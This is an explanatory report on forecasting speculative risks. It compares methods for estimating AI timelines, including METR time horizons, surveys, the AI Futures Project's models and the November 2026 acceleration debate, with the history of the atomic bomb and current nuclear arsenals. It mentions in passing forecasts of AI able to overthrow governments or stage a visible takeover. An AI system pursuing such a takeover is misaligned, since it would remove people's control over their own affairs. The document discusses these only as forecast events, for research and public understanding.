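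Davidson chose the first-year chance by looking at broader classes that AI belongs to, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He favoured values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and called the choice highly subjective. The estimate also depends on how effort is measured. His central case gave a 4% chance by 2036 when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted researchers' working years, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. The last two were higher because he expected research work and computing power to grow so fast that the next few years would contain many more attempts than a quiet decade in the past. His overall estimate was 8% by 2036, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

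Davidson meant this as a starting point. He pictured someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received one letter a year reporting how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had succeeded yet. That person would not know whether today's systems can barely play draughts or have solved a Millennium Prize problem.

A forecaster who has evidence about the technology should adjust the prior according to how much better that evidence fits an early arrival than a late one. Suppose the prior chance of arrival within 20 years is 5%. Evidence that is ten times as likely if arrival is that close than if it is not raises the chance to about 35%, and evidence that is a hundred times as likely raises it to about 84%. With evidence that strong, starting at 8% instead of 5% makes little difference. Drexler's nanomachines have no working prototypes, so there is little evidence and the estimate depends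 mostly on the prior. For AI in 2026 there is a great deal of evidence, but people disagree about how strongly it favours an early date.

### Extending a trend to a threshold

If some measure of a technology has been improving steadily, a forecaster can extend the trend to the level that seems dangerous. The best-known example for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time human experts on a range of software tasks, then find the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. They call this the AI's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this measure puts weak and strong systems on one scale, whereas most tests quickly become too easy for AI.

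Suppose an AI's time horizon is 16 hours. One forecaster thinks the dangerous level is 128 hours, or about three working weeks, which is three doublings away. Another thinks it is about 16,000 hours, or eight working years, which is ten doublings away. If each doubling takes four to eight months, the possible dates range from 12 months to 80 months away, or nearly seven years. Data can settle the doubling time but not the threshold, and the threshold affects the date more in this example. Even if both forecasters agree on a doubling time of six months, one expects the dangerous level in 18 months and the other in five years.

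Even the starting point depends on the success rate required. In late 2025 METR measured a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the horizon fell to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The difference is more than three doublings, which equals 14 to 27 months of progress at the doubling rates above.

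The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has published how such choices affected its forecasts of when an "automated coder" will arrive. It defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, mainly because of new measurements. Daniel Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

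By August the group had become somewhat less confident in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder. People also disagreed strongly about whether the trend would bend upwards, and the answer could change the forecast enormously. The group now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, which is closer to the event they care about but harder to measure.

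A trend is also weak evidence about abilities that were not measured. Second Thoughts complained that many readers took METR's early results as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years, though METR had tested AI on software tasks.

### Asking experts

Surveys reach specialists who would never publish a date of their own. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports one of the largest, which 2,778 researchers answered in late 2023. The group as a whole gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave a 50% chance that by 2116 machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply.

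Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Respondents' dates for the two should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Their answers also implied later dates when the researchers named a year and asked for a probability than when the researchers named a probability and asked for a year. Many respondents probably had no settled timeline and worked one out from whatever the question made them think of.

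The answers have also held up poorly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the estimated date for tasks moved 13 years earlier. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected the 2026 breakthrough in mathematics to come decades later than it did.

Forecasters now also rely on surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their own work. The answers depend on wording here too. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but increasing the value of the work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects they had in mind its earlier findings on how badly people judge these effects.

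One of those findings came from a 2025 experiment in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the result. The programmers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The experiment used tools from early 2025, so it can't be used to estimate the size of today's speed-ups. It does show that people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds up or slows down their own work.

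### Modelling the path

An explicit model divides the route to a technology into parts and estimates each one. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. She then estimated when cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets would make the training affordable. Her median estimate was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

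Modellers are rarely sure of any single input, so they give each one a range. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates an arrival date and repeats this thousands of times, and the dates form a timeline distribution. Critics can then dispute a particular input instead of the whole forecast. But a model contains only the steps that somebody has thought of, so its dates will be too early if a step is missing and too late if there is an unnoticed shortcut. The estimate of 10 to 50 years for mirror-image bacteria is an informal example of the method.

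Feedback makes the dates even more sensitive. Suppose a technology needs ten more years of work at today's speed. If the technology helps with its own research so that the speed doubles every two years, the work takes a little over four years. If the speed doubles every year, it takes three. The AI Futures Project's model includes such a loop, because AI already helps to build better AI, and small changes in the loop's strength can move the result by years.

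The group has moved its dates both later and earlier. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group published a new version of its model at the end of December 2025, which put superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2034, about three years later than before. Less than a year later, the group had returned to an estimate of 2027 for the milestone just before superintelligence.

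### The forecasts of November 2026

The main cause of that change was an assessment by METR. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They also concluded that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

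This was a measurement of present speed, not a forecast, and it concerned "well-specified tasks", where success is easy to define. The main evidence was a combined score on many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Outsiders cannot check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers.

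Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) turned the assessment into a forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed the work down. They meant AI that a company would rather rely on alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

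Lifland and colleagues reached these dates in several ways. Most of their simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. They also used their explicit model. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of that by November at under 4%. So they kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 speed-up, and in those the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The date was later when they also required the histories to match a lower speed-up in May.

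Discarding histories that conflict with the evidence is a legitimate way to learn from it. But when more than 96% of them must be discarded, the model is probably wrong in some way, and the remaining histories may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, but they are not independent of one another, since several depend on figures from Anthropic or on its employees' impressions of their own productivity.

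The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but argued two weeks later in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that people were reading too much into them. AI that excels at AI research might still lack the data to master other fields. METR's assessment does not address this possibility, which leaves an important gap in the argument for superintelligence in 2027. Someone who doubted in October that automated AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence had no reason to change their mind in November.

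Tadepalli also disputed how much of the acceleration was due to AI. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24, according to a model Tadepalli borrowed from another researcher. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

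Tadepalli also challenged the employees' own reports. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli had used them in his earlier analysis, where he assumed a more cautious factor of 7. He now calculated that even a factor of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. OpenAI had asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the newest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. On the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3.

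The comparison is a little unfair, because an OpenAI researcher with GPT-5.2 is already faster than one with no AI, and the two companies may differ. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably above 1.3. But two questions about roughly the same thing gave answers of 12 and 1.3, so any forecast based on self-reports is very uncertain. With a speed-up of about 1.3 for individual researchers, the borrowed model gives at most a 1.12-fold acceleration of overall progress. Multiplying that by the 1.24 from extra experiments gives about 1.4, which is well below METR's 1.9 but matches the figure for all developers together.

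*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who disagree about the feedback loop itself. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that, before 2029, AI will improve itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert. Erdil gives about 20%, because he sees too little evidence that AI could keep making large advances with a fixed supply of computing power. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

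Other published estimates were for different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reported that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down. The broadest distribution published that summer, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, was for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The same blog gave even odds that another ten years would pass before AI actually did half of them.

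| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
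| Daniel Kokotajlo | Rapid self-improvement to beyond any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Astral Codex Ten (June 2026) | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the estimates are for different events. For example, "2027" refers to AI that does AI research, while "2040" refers to AI that does everything. Kokotajlo and Erdil both put a number on only one event, and they agreed that the difference between their estimates, a factor of about two and a half, was not huge. None of the estimates is a probability of catastrophe. Mowshowitz lists several later events that people also call "timelines", including the point after which humans can no longer change course, a visible takeover by AI, and everyone's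 death.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* came out in March 2026, before any of these forecasts, but deals with the same kind of disagreement. Ord thinks most people should not pick a side. When two equally capable and well-informed people disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time. Someone who adopts a narrow range of dates therefore gives far too little weight to the chance that the others are right. The people who disagree come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all their evidence.

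He adds that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo was known for short timelines, but his published distribution for AI as good as top human experts had an 80% interval running from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's own forecast was for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the pace of scientific progress. His median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years.

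The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average their probabilities for each date. Suppose one expert has an 80% interval from 2027 to 2032, and another has one from 2035 to 2060. The average's 80% interval starts when the first expert gives a 20% chance that arrival has happened and ends when the second gives an 80% chance, so it covers most of both ranges. Its median falls between 2032 and 2035, a period in which neither expert thinks arrival is likely.

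One objection to averaging is that a person who has examined the evidence need not average in everyone else's opinion. Philosophers debate this question as the problem of peer disagreement. If someone checks a sum twice and finds the mistake in a friend's working, the friend's answer no longer deserves equal weight. A forecaster who has found a definite flaw in the case for 2027 or for 2040 is in a similar position. Averaging also requires deciding whose opinions to include. AI safety researchers as a group will give much earlier dates than conference authors, and ten people who rely on the same METR assessment do not provide ten independent opinions.

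The disagreement is hard to resolve because people on both sides believe they have found the flaw. Lifland and colleagues studied the METR assessment closely, as did Tadepalli, but they reached opposite conclusions about 2027. Past results do not settle the matter either. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, pooling everyone's answers worked well overall, but most participants underestimated AI.

Ord's argument is most convincing for people who have not studied the evidence in detail, which includes most of those who have to make decisions about AI. It is weaker where some people have seen more evidence than others. METR's staff read material that Anthropic later redacted, so an outsider has some reason to give more weight to their view than to their critics'. A broad distribution can also shift with new evidence. Someone who shared Ord's median of 2038 in March could accept the November evidence,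 move the median several years earlier and still have an interval decades wide.

Forecasters who trust their own analysis must also choose which number to publish. If everyone publishes an estimate already averaged with everyone else's, the same few opinions get counted repeatedly, and the agreement looks stronger than it is. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing the estimate they made before averaging and using the averaged one for their own decisions.

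## How did nuclear weapons look before they existed?

The first atomic bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. Nobody can yet score the AI forecasts of November 2026, but we know the outcome of this older case, so we can ask what a careful person had reason to believe at each point in the twelve years before the test.

### Moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of British scientists that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Physicists knew that nuclei held a great deal of energy, but getting a useful amount would mean releasing it from more than a hundred billion billion of them, and nobody had a way to do that. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Rutherford repeated the dismissal until he died in 1937.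 He seems to have been less sure in private, since he told a minister at the War Office that he had a hunch nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that year, read about the speech in a newspaper. Soon afterwards, while crossing a London street, he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, discovered the year before, can enter a nucleus easily because they have no electric charge. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two would lead to four, then eight, and so on. After 67 doublings, one reaction would have become more than a hundred billion billion.

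Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934. He described the minimum amount of material it would need, now called the critical mass, and the reaction's possible use in explosives. The War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936, after he wrote that the process could contribute to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

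But Szilard did not know which element would work. Hargittai's *Leo Szilard* recounts that he considered beryllium and iodine but had no money for a systematic search. In Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, says other physicists took so little interest because Szilard's patent assumed a nuclear reaction that nobody knew to exist. Szilard's proposals also included particles that turned out to be unstable and reactions that would have released little or no energy. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work.

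Szilard's idea is an example of predicting what a technology will do without predicting how it will work. He described the effect of the missing discovery quite accurately, but he could not say what the discovery was or when it would come.

From 1934, Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and thought they were making new, heavier elements, when they were splitting the nucleus, the reaction that powers an atomic bomb. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nucleus might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and few people paid attention. A careful person in 1937 could reasonably have given a very low probability to an atomic bomb being built within ten years, yet the first was built within eight.

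### The spring of 1939

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons can split uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of this process, called fission, within weeks. In the previous six years only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction. After news of fission came out in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently thought of a chain reaction within about a week.

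Physicists next needed to find out how many neutrons each fission released. Szilard ran a small experiment in New York and found that fission did release some. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published two papers in *Nature*, on 18 March and 22 April, and the second gave an average of 3.5 per fission. The modern figure is about 2.5, but any number comfortably above one made a chain reaction possible in principle. On 29 April *The New York Times* reported on the possibility of huge explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day.

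Fermi and Szilard disagreed about how seriously to take the danger, though both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down a dramatic possibility until the evidence was stronger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. Ord points out that the word has the same two meanings in arguments about AI, where researchers call it conservative to assume slow progress and safety specialists call it conservative to assume fast progress.

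There were also good reasons for doubt. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits readily, and it is chemically identical to the rest. Niels Bohr said that separating enough of it would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. In May the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of 44 tons for the critical mass, or 13 tons inside a shell that reflected neutrons back, far too heavy for any aircraft to carry.

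Some people went further and treated such obstacles as permanent. In 1940 *Scientific American* published J. Harrington's article "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". It reported a French experiment in which the chain reaction died out because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more nuclei. The French team had warned that this might be true only of their set-up, a mass of uranium under water, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it was true in general. The blog post *Don’t Worry* explains that this was a mistake because the experiment showed what uranium did under one set of conditions, and engineers could change those conditions by slowing the neutrons down or by using a form of the metal that fast neutrons can split.

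By mid-1939, a well-informed person could know that a chain reaction was probably possible, but not whether a bomb would need kilograms or tons of material, or whether it was years or decades away.

### From tons to kilograms

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, changed the estimate in early 1940. Britain classed them as enemy aliens and kept them out of radar work, but let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive. They asked what would happen in nearly pure uranium-235 if nothing slowed the neutrons. Slow neutrons would make the uranium heat up and blow itself apart before much of it had reacted, but with fast neutrons a real explosion was possible. They calculated a critical mass of about 0.6 kilograms and sent the result secretly to the British government, which set up the MAUD committee to study whether a bomb was feasible.

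They could make this calculation five years before anyone had a bomb because it depends on very few numbers. A neutron inside a lump of uranium-235 either splits a nucleus or escapes through the surface. The larger the lump, the smaller the share that escapes, and above a certain size the reaction sustains itself. In 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, used a formula that comes to this:

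*critical radius = 1.8 × √(distance to fission × distance to collision ÷ extra neutrons per fission) × correction*

The two distances in the formula are how far a neutron travels on average before it splits a nucleus, about 17 centimetres, and before a collision changes its direction, about 4 centimetres. Each fission releases about 2.57 neutrons, one of which replaces the neutron that caused it, leaving 1.57 extra. The formula gives a radius of about 12 centimetres before a correction for the sphere's small size, which multiplies the radius by 0.74 and reduces it to just under 9 centimetres. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, finds that the formula gives a mass of 55 kilograms, compared with 46 from the best modern simulation.

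Physicists could measure each of these quantities on tiny samples, and the British inferred the values for uranium-235 from experiments on natural uranium. Before fission was discovered, physicists had no known reaction to measure. Szilard wrote in 1934 that a critical mass must exist, but he had no distances or neutron counts to put into a formula.

The formula magnifies errors, however. If nuclei are half as easy to hit as a physicist believes, both distances double, so the radius doubles and the mass is eight times larger. Frisch and Peierls overestimated the chance of fission about eightfold, apparently because they relied on a Paris measurement of every kind of collision in natural uranium. An American measurement from 1939 had already indicated a much lower value, but they seem not to have known about it. James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, knew about it and had new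 measurements made at Liverpool.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| July 1941 | MAUD committee | 9 kg, or 43 kg on pessimistic assumptions |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences committee | 2 to 100 kg |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and Robert Oppenheimer | 5 kg |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | 60 kg |
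| Today | Computer simulation | 46 kg |

The estimates did not improve steadily, and Mark Chadwick attributes some of their later accuracy to luck. In 1943 physicists still overestimated the chance of fission and underestimated the number of neutrons, and the two errors partly cancelled. The most useful entry in the table may be the American range of November 1941, which was wide but contained the right answer. A bomb was worth considering at any value in that range.

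### The MAUD report

The MAUD committee concluded in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible and likely to be decisive in the war. Ord compared the committee's main estimates with what happened.

| | MAUD estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the uranium-235 plant | $20 million | At least $870 million |
| Operating cost per bomb | $1.4 million | About $97 million |
| Uranium-235 per bomb | 10 kg | About 50 kg |
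| Energy of the explosion | 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons of TNT |

The MAUD committee underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than 40 and the operating cost per bomb by a factor of about 70. The explosion released about four times as much energy as the committee predicted. Some of these errors are connected, because the Hiroshima bomb contained five or six times as much uranium-235 as the committee had expected, which was more than the bomb needed. Per kilogram of uranium-235, the committee underestimated the operating cost by a factor of only about 12 to 14, and its prediction of the explosive energy was close.

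Predictions about the physics were more accurate than the cost estimates because the physics depended on a few measurable properties of one nucleus, while the costs depended on separating uranium isotopes on an industrial scale, which nobody had done. In October 1941, for example, James Chadwick told American visitors that an explosion was 99% certain if pure uranium-235 could be made available.

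Forecasts of the date were more accurate than forecasts of the cost. In late 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, predicted that bomb production would begin around the end of 1944 and cost $400 million. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, after about $2 billion had been spent. Wellerstein considers the accuracy of the date something of a coincidence, since the project did not go quite as Bush had planned. Ord gives more credit to good timetabling and to a budget that let the managers pursue several methods at once and spend more on whichever fell behind. The distinction between grind and insight suggests that the timing of work whose steps are known may be fairly predictable, but in this case it was predictable partly because the government was willing to pay five times the estimate.

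A government decision made work on the bomb start in earnest. American spending was more than a hundred times higher in the last three years of the project than in the first three. As late as 1941, American advisers thought a bomb would probably be too difficult to justify the effort. A forecaster in 1939 could have known all the physics and still been wrong by years about when the bomb would arrive, because that depended on whether some government would commit a large part of its industry to an unproven weapon.

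### What early action achieved

In 2015 Katja Grace examined whether Szilard had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, published her study and summarises its conclusions in *New report*. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible, that it could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. His actions had less effect than his reputation suggests.

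It is unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, but it did neither. Wellerstein thinks its main use was to keep Szilard thinking about the subject, so that he was better prepared than anyone else when fission was discovered.

In 1939 and 1940, Szilard campaigned for secrecy and persuaded physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark to hold back results on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him. Joliot-Curie refused and published his neutron measurements, which prompted several governments to start nuclear programmes. The campaign still led physicists to set up a system for reviewing sensitive papers before publication, which later became part of the US government's secrecy system. Wellerstein regards this as Szilard's most important contribution.

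Grace's study concludes that these efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation, though perhaps without making much difference. One withheld result illustrates the uncertainty. Fermi had found that graphite was good at slowing neutrons in a reactor. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Fermi's silence may not have mattered much, because Soviet physicists published the correct result in a prominent journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently missed it.

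The German programme had larger problems. About half of the country's prominent nuclear physicists had emigrated after Hitler came to power. Those who stayed seem never to have considered a fast-neutron bomb, and for most of the war they used an inefficient reactor design. In 1942 they had experimental evidence that a reactor could work, but did not use it to argue for a much larger effort. Money was available, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the atomic bomb.

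Szilard also persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt in August 1939. Hargittai repeats the usual account that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, but Grace and Wellerstein disagree. The letter led to a small committee, whose chairman later filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. The programme grew only after the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why nobody had replied.

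The Allied scientists were working against a second speculative threat, a German bomb, which never came close to being built. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Ord considers the race reasonable on the evidence available at the time, since Germany had started early and had the industry to succeed. By 1945 the race had also produced the weapon that Szilard feared. Acting early on a speculative threat can make it arrive sooner. The scientists could see that risk but had no safe way to find out what the Germans were doing.

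### Would the atmosphere catch fire?

In the summer of 1942 Teller raised a more purely speculative threat. An atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, and it might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to fuse their neighbours, until the whole atmosphere had burned. There was a similar concern about hydrogen in the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

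Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the other physicists that a runaway reaction could not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, LA-602. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. In very hot air, electrons turn much of the energy into radiation, and most of that escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists compared the two rates using assumptions that deliberately exaggerated the danger, such as that nitrogen nuclei would react far more readily than was likely. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses were larger than the gains at any temperature.

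The safety margin became uncomfortably small at the highest temperatures in the report, but no bomb of the time could heat enough air to those temperatures. In the report's example, heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius that far would take the energy from completely splitting more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, while the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms.

Physicists could largely settle this question by analysis before the test because the feared event was a single physical process. Nobody had seen the atmosphere burn, but they understood how hot matter loses energy, and they did not need the exact rate of fusion if even an exaggerated rate was too slow to replace the lost energy. They could not have bounded the risk of nuclear war this way, because that risk depends on what governments decide.

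It is less certain how firmly physicists had settled by July 1945 that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. LA-602 appeared a year after Trinity. Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that he has seen references to an unpublished 1943 report but not the report itself, and that he cannot tell whether the wartime argument was exactly the same as the one in LA-602. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was trying to reassure people about the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the contrast. LA-602 ends by noting a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and recommends further work.

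That admission matters because exaggerating the known reactions doesn't protect against one that everybody has overlooked. American bomb designers made this kind of error before the 1954 Castle Bravo test. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted. Ord argues that a calculation on which humanity's survival depends should have less than a 1% chance of a major error, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to be sure the wartime calculation met that standard. The cases differ somewhat, because the Bravo designers were making a best estimate, while the wartime scientists were calculating an upper limit. But his criticism of the procedure seems right. A few scientists who wanted the bomb to work checked the danger in secret, and he suggests that an independent team should have analysed it.

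Later work supported their answer. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

### How many similar warnings were wrong?

People remember Szilard because he was right, so his story is a poor guide to how often such warnings come true. People often tell it as a simple lesson in which experts scoffed at a speculative danger, a lone physicist foresaw it, and twelve years later it was real. Suppose fifty scientists in the 1930s had each warned of a different unproven weapon, and only one of those weapons had appeared. The warnings would have a success rate of 2%, but a historian who started with the weapons that exist and looked for people who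 had foreseen them would find one warning and one success.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) reports a search for cases in which people acted on a new kind of risk about fifteen years ahead, while leading scientists were unconcerned and there was little chance to learn from feedback. The aim was to find out whether such efforts are rarely made or usually fail. All four examples it lists concern nuclear weapons. Three are Szilard's patent, his secrecy campaign and his letter with Einstein, and the fourth is *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs. The list includes no warning about a danger that turned out not to exist, which shows how hard such cases are to find, and without them nobody can calculate a success rate. Some of the examples also fall short of fifteen years, since the patent came eleven years before the bomb and the letter six.

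The same history includes false alarms. In 1939 people worried that uranium samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. Teller's warning that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere was wrong. In 1943 some of the best American physicists feared that Germany might poison Allied food supplies with radioactive material, and they began theoretical work on doing the same before further analysis persuaded them that the Germans were unlikely to try it. In 1975 a radiation physicist revived the fear of atmospheric ignition in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and drew several rebuttals. These cases show that able people in this field raised false alarms, but there are too few of them to estimate the rate of false alarms.

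The same problem affects the lesson about experts. Ord cites Rutherford to argue that confident dismissals by prominent scientists are weaker evidence than they seem. But Rutherford's remark is famous because it was wrong, and people rarely collect correct dismissals, such as those of perpetual-motion machines. His error shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about what is possible, but not how often this happens.

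Fairly modest work was usually enough to separate the true warnings from the false ones in this history. A few weeks of calculation answered most of Teller's question, and small experiments in early 1939 showed that Szilard's chain reaction was plausible. Testing Szilard's idea in 1934 would have meant bombarding one element after another with neutrons, and Wellerstein says Szilard planned to begin with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. Szilard was later glad he had not made the search in Britain, because he thought success might have given Germany the bomb first.

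## How does today's evidence on nuclear war differ from evidence on a speculative threat?

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, so nobody needs to estimate when they will arrive. The open question is the hazard rate of nuclear war, meaning the chance that one starts in a given year. The evidence is strong on the weapons themselves, weaker on how likely anyone is to use them, and weakest on whether a nuclear war could end humanity.

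### What people have counted and measured

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and the rest were retired. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that armed forces keep ballistic missiles carrying 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert.

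Governments keep the exact numbers secret, so these figures are estimates. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in a count for the Federation of American Scientists, give the same totals but estimate 3,912 deployed warheads instead of 4,012. That difference hardly affects the risk, whereas with a speculative threat there may be nothing to count.

The effects of a single explosion are also well documented. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, and governments have since carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests. But *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies study ordered by the US Congress, concludes that even Hiroshima and Nagasaki offer only limited information about the likelihood and consequences of a conflict with today's weapons.

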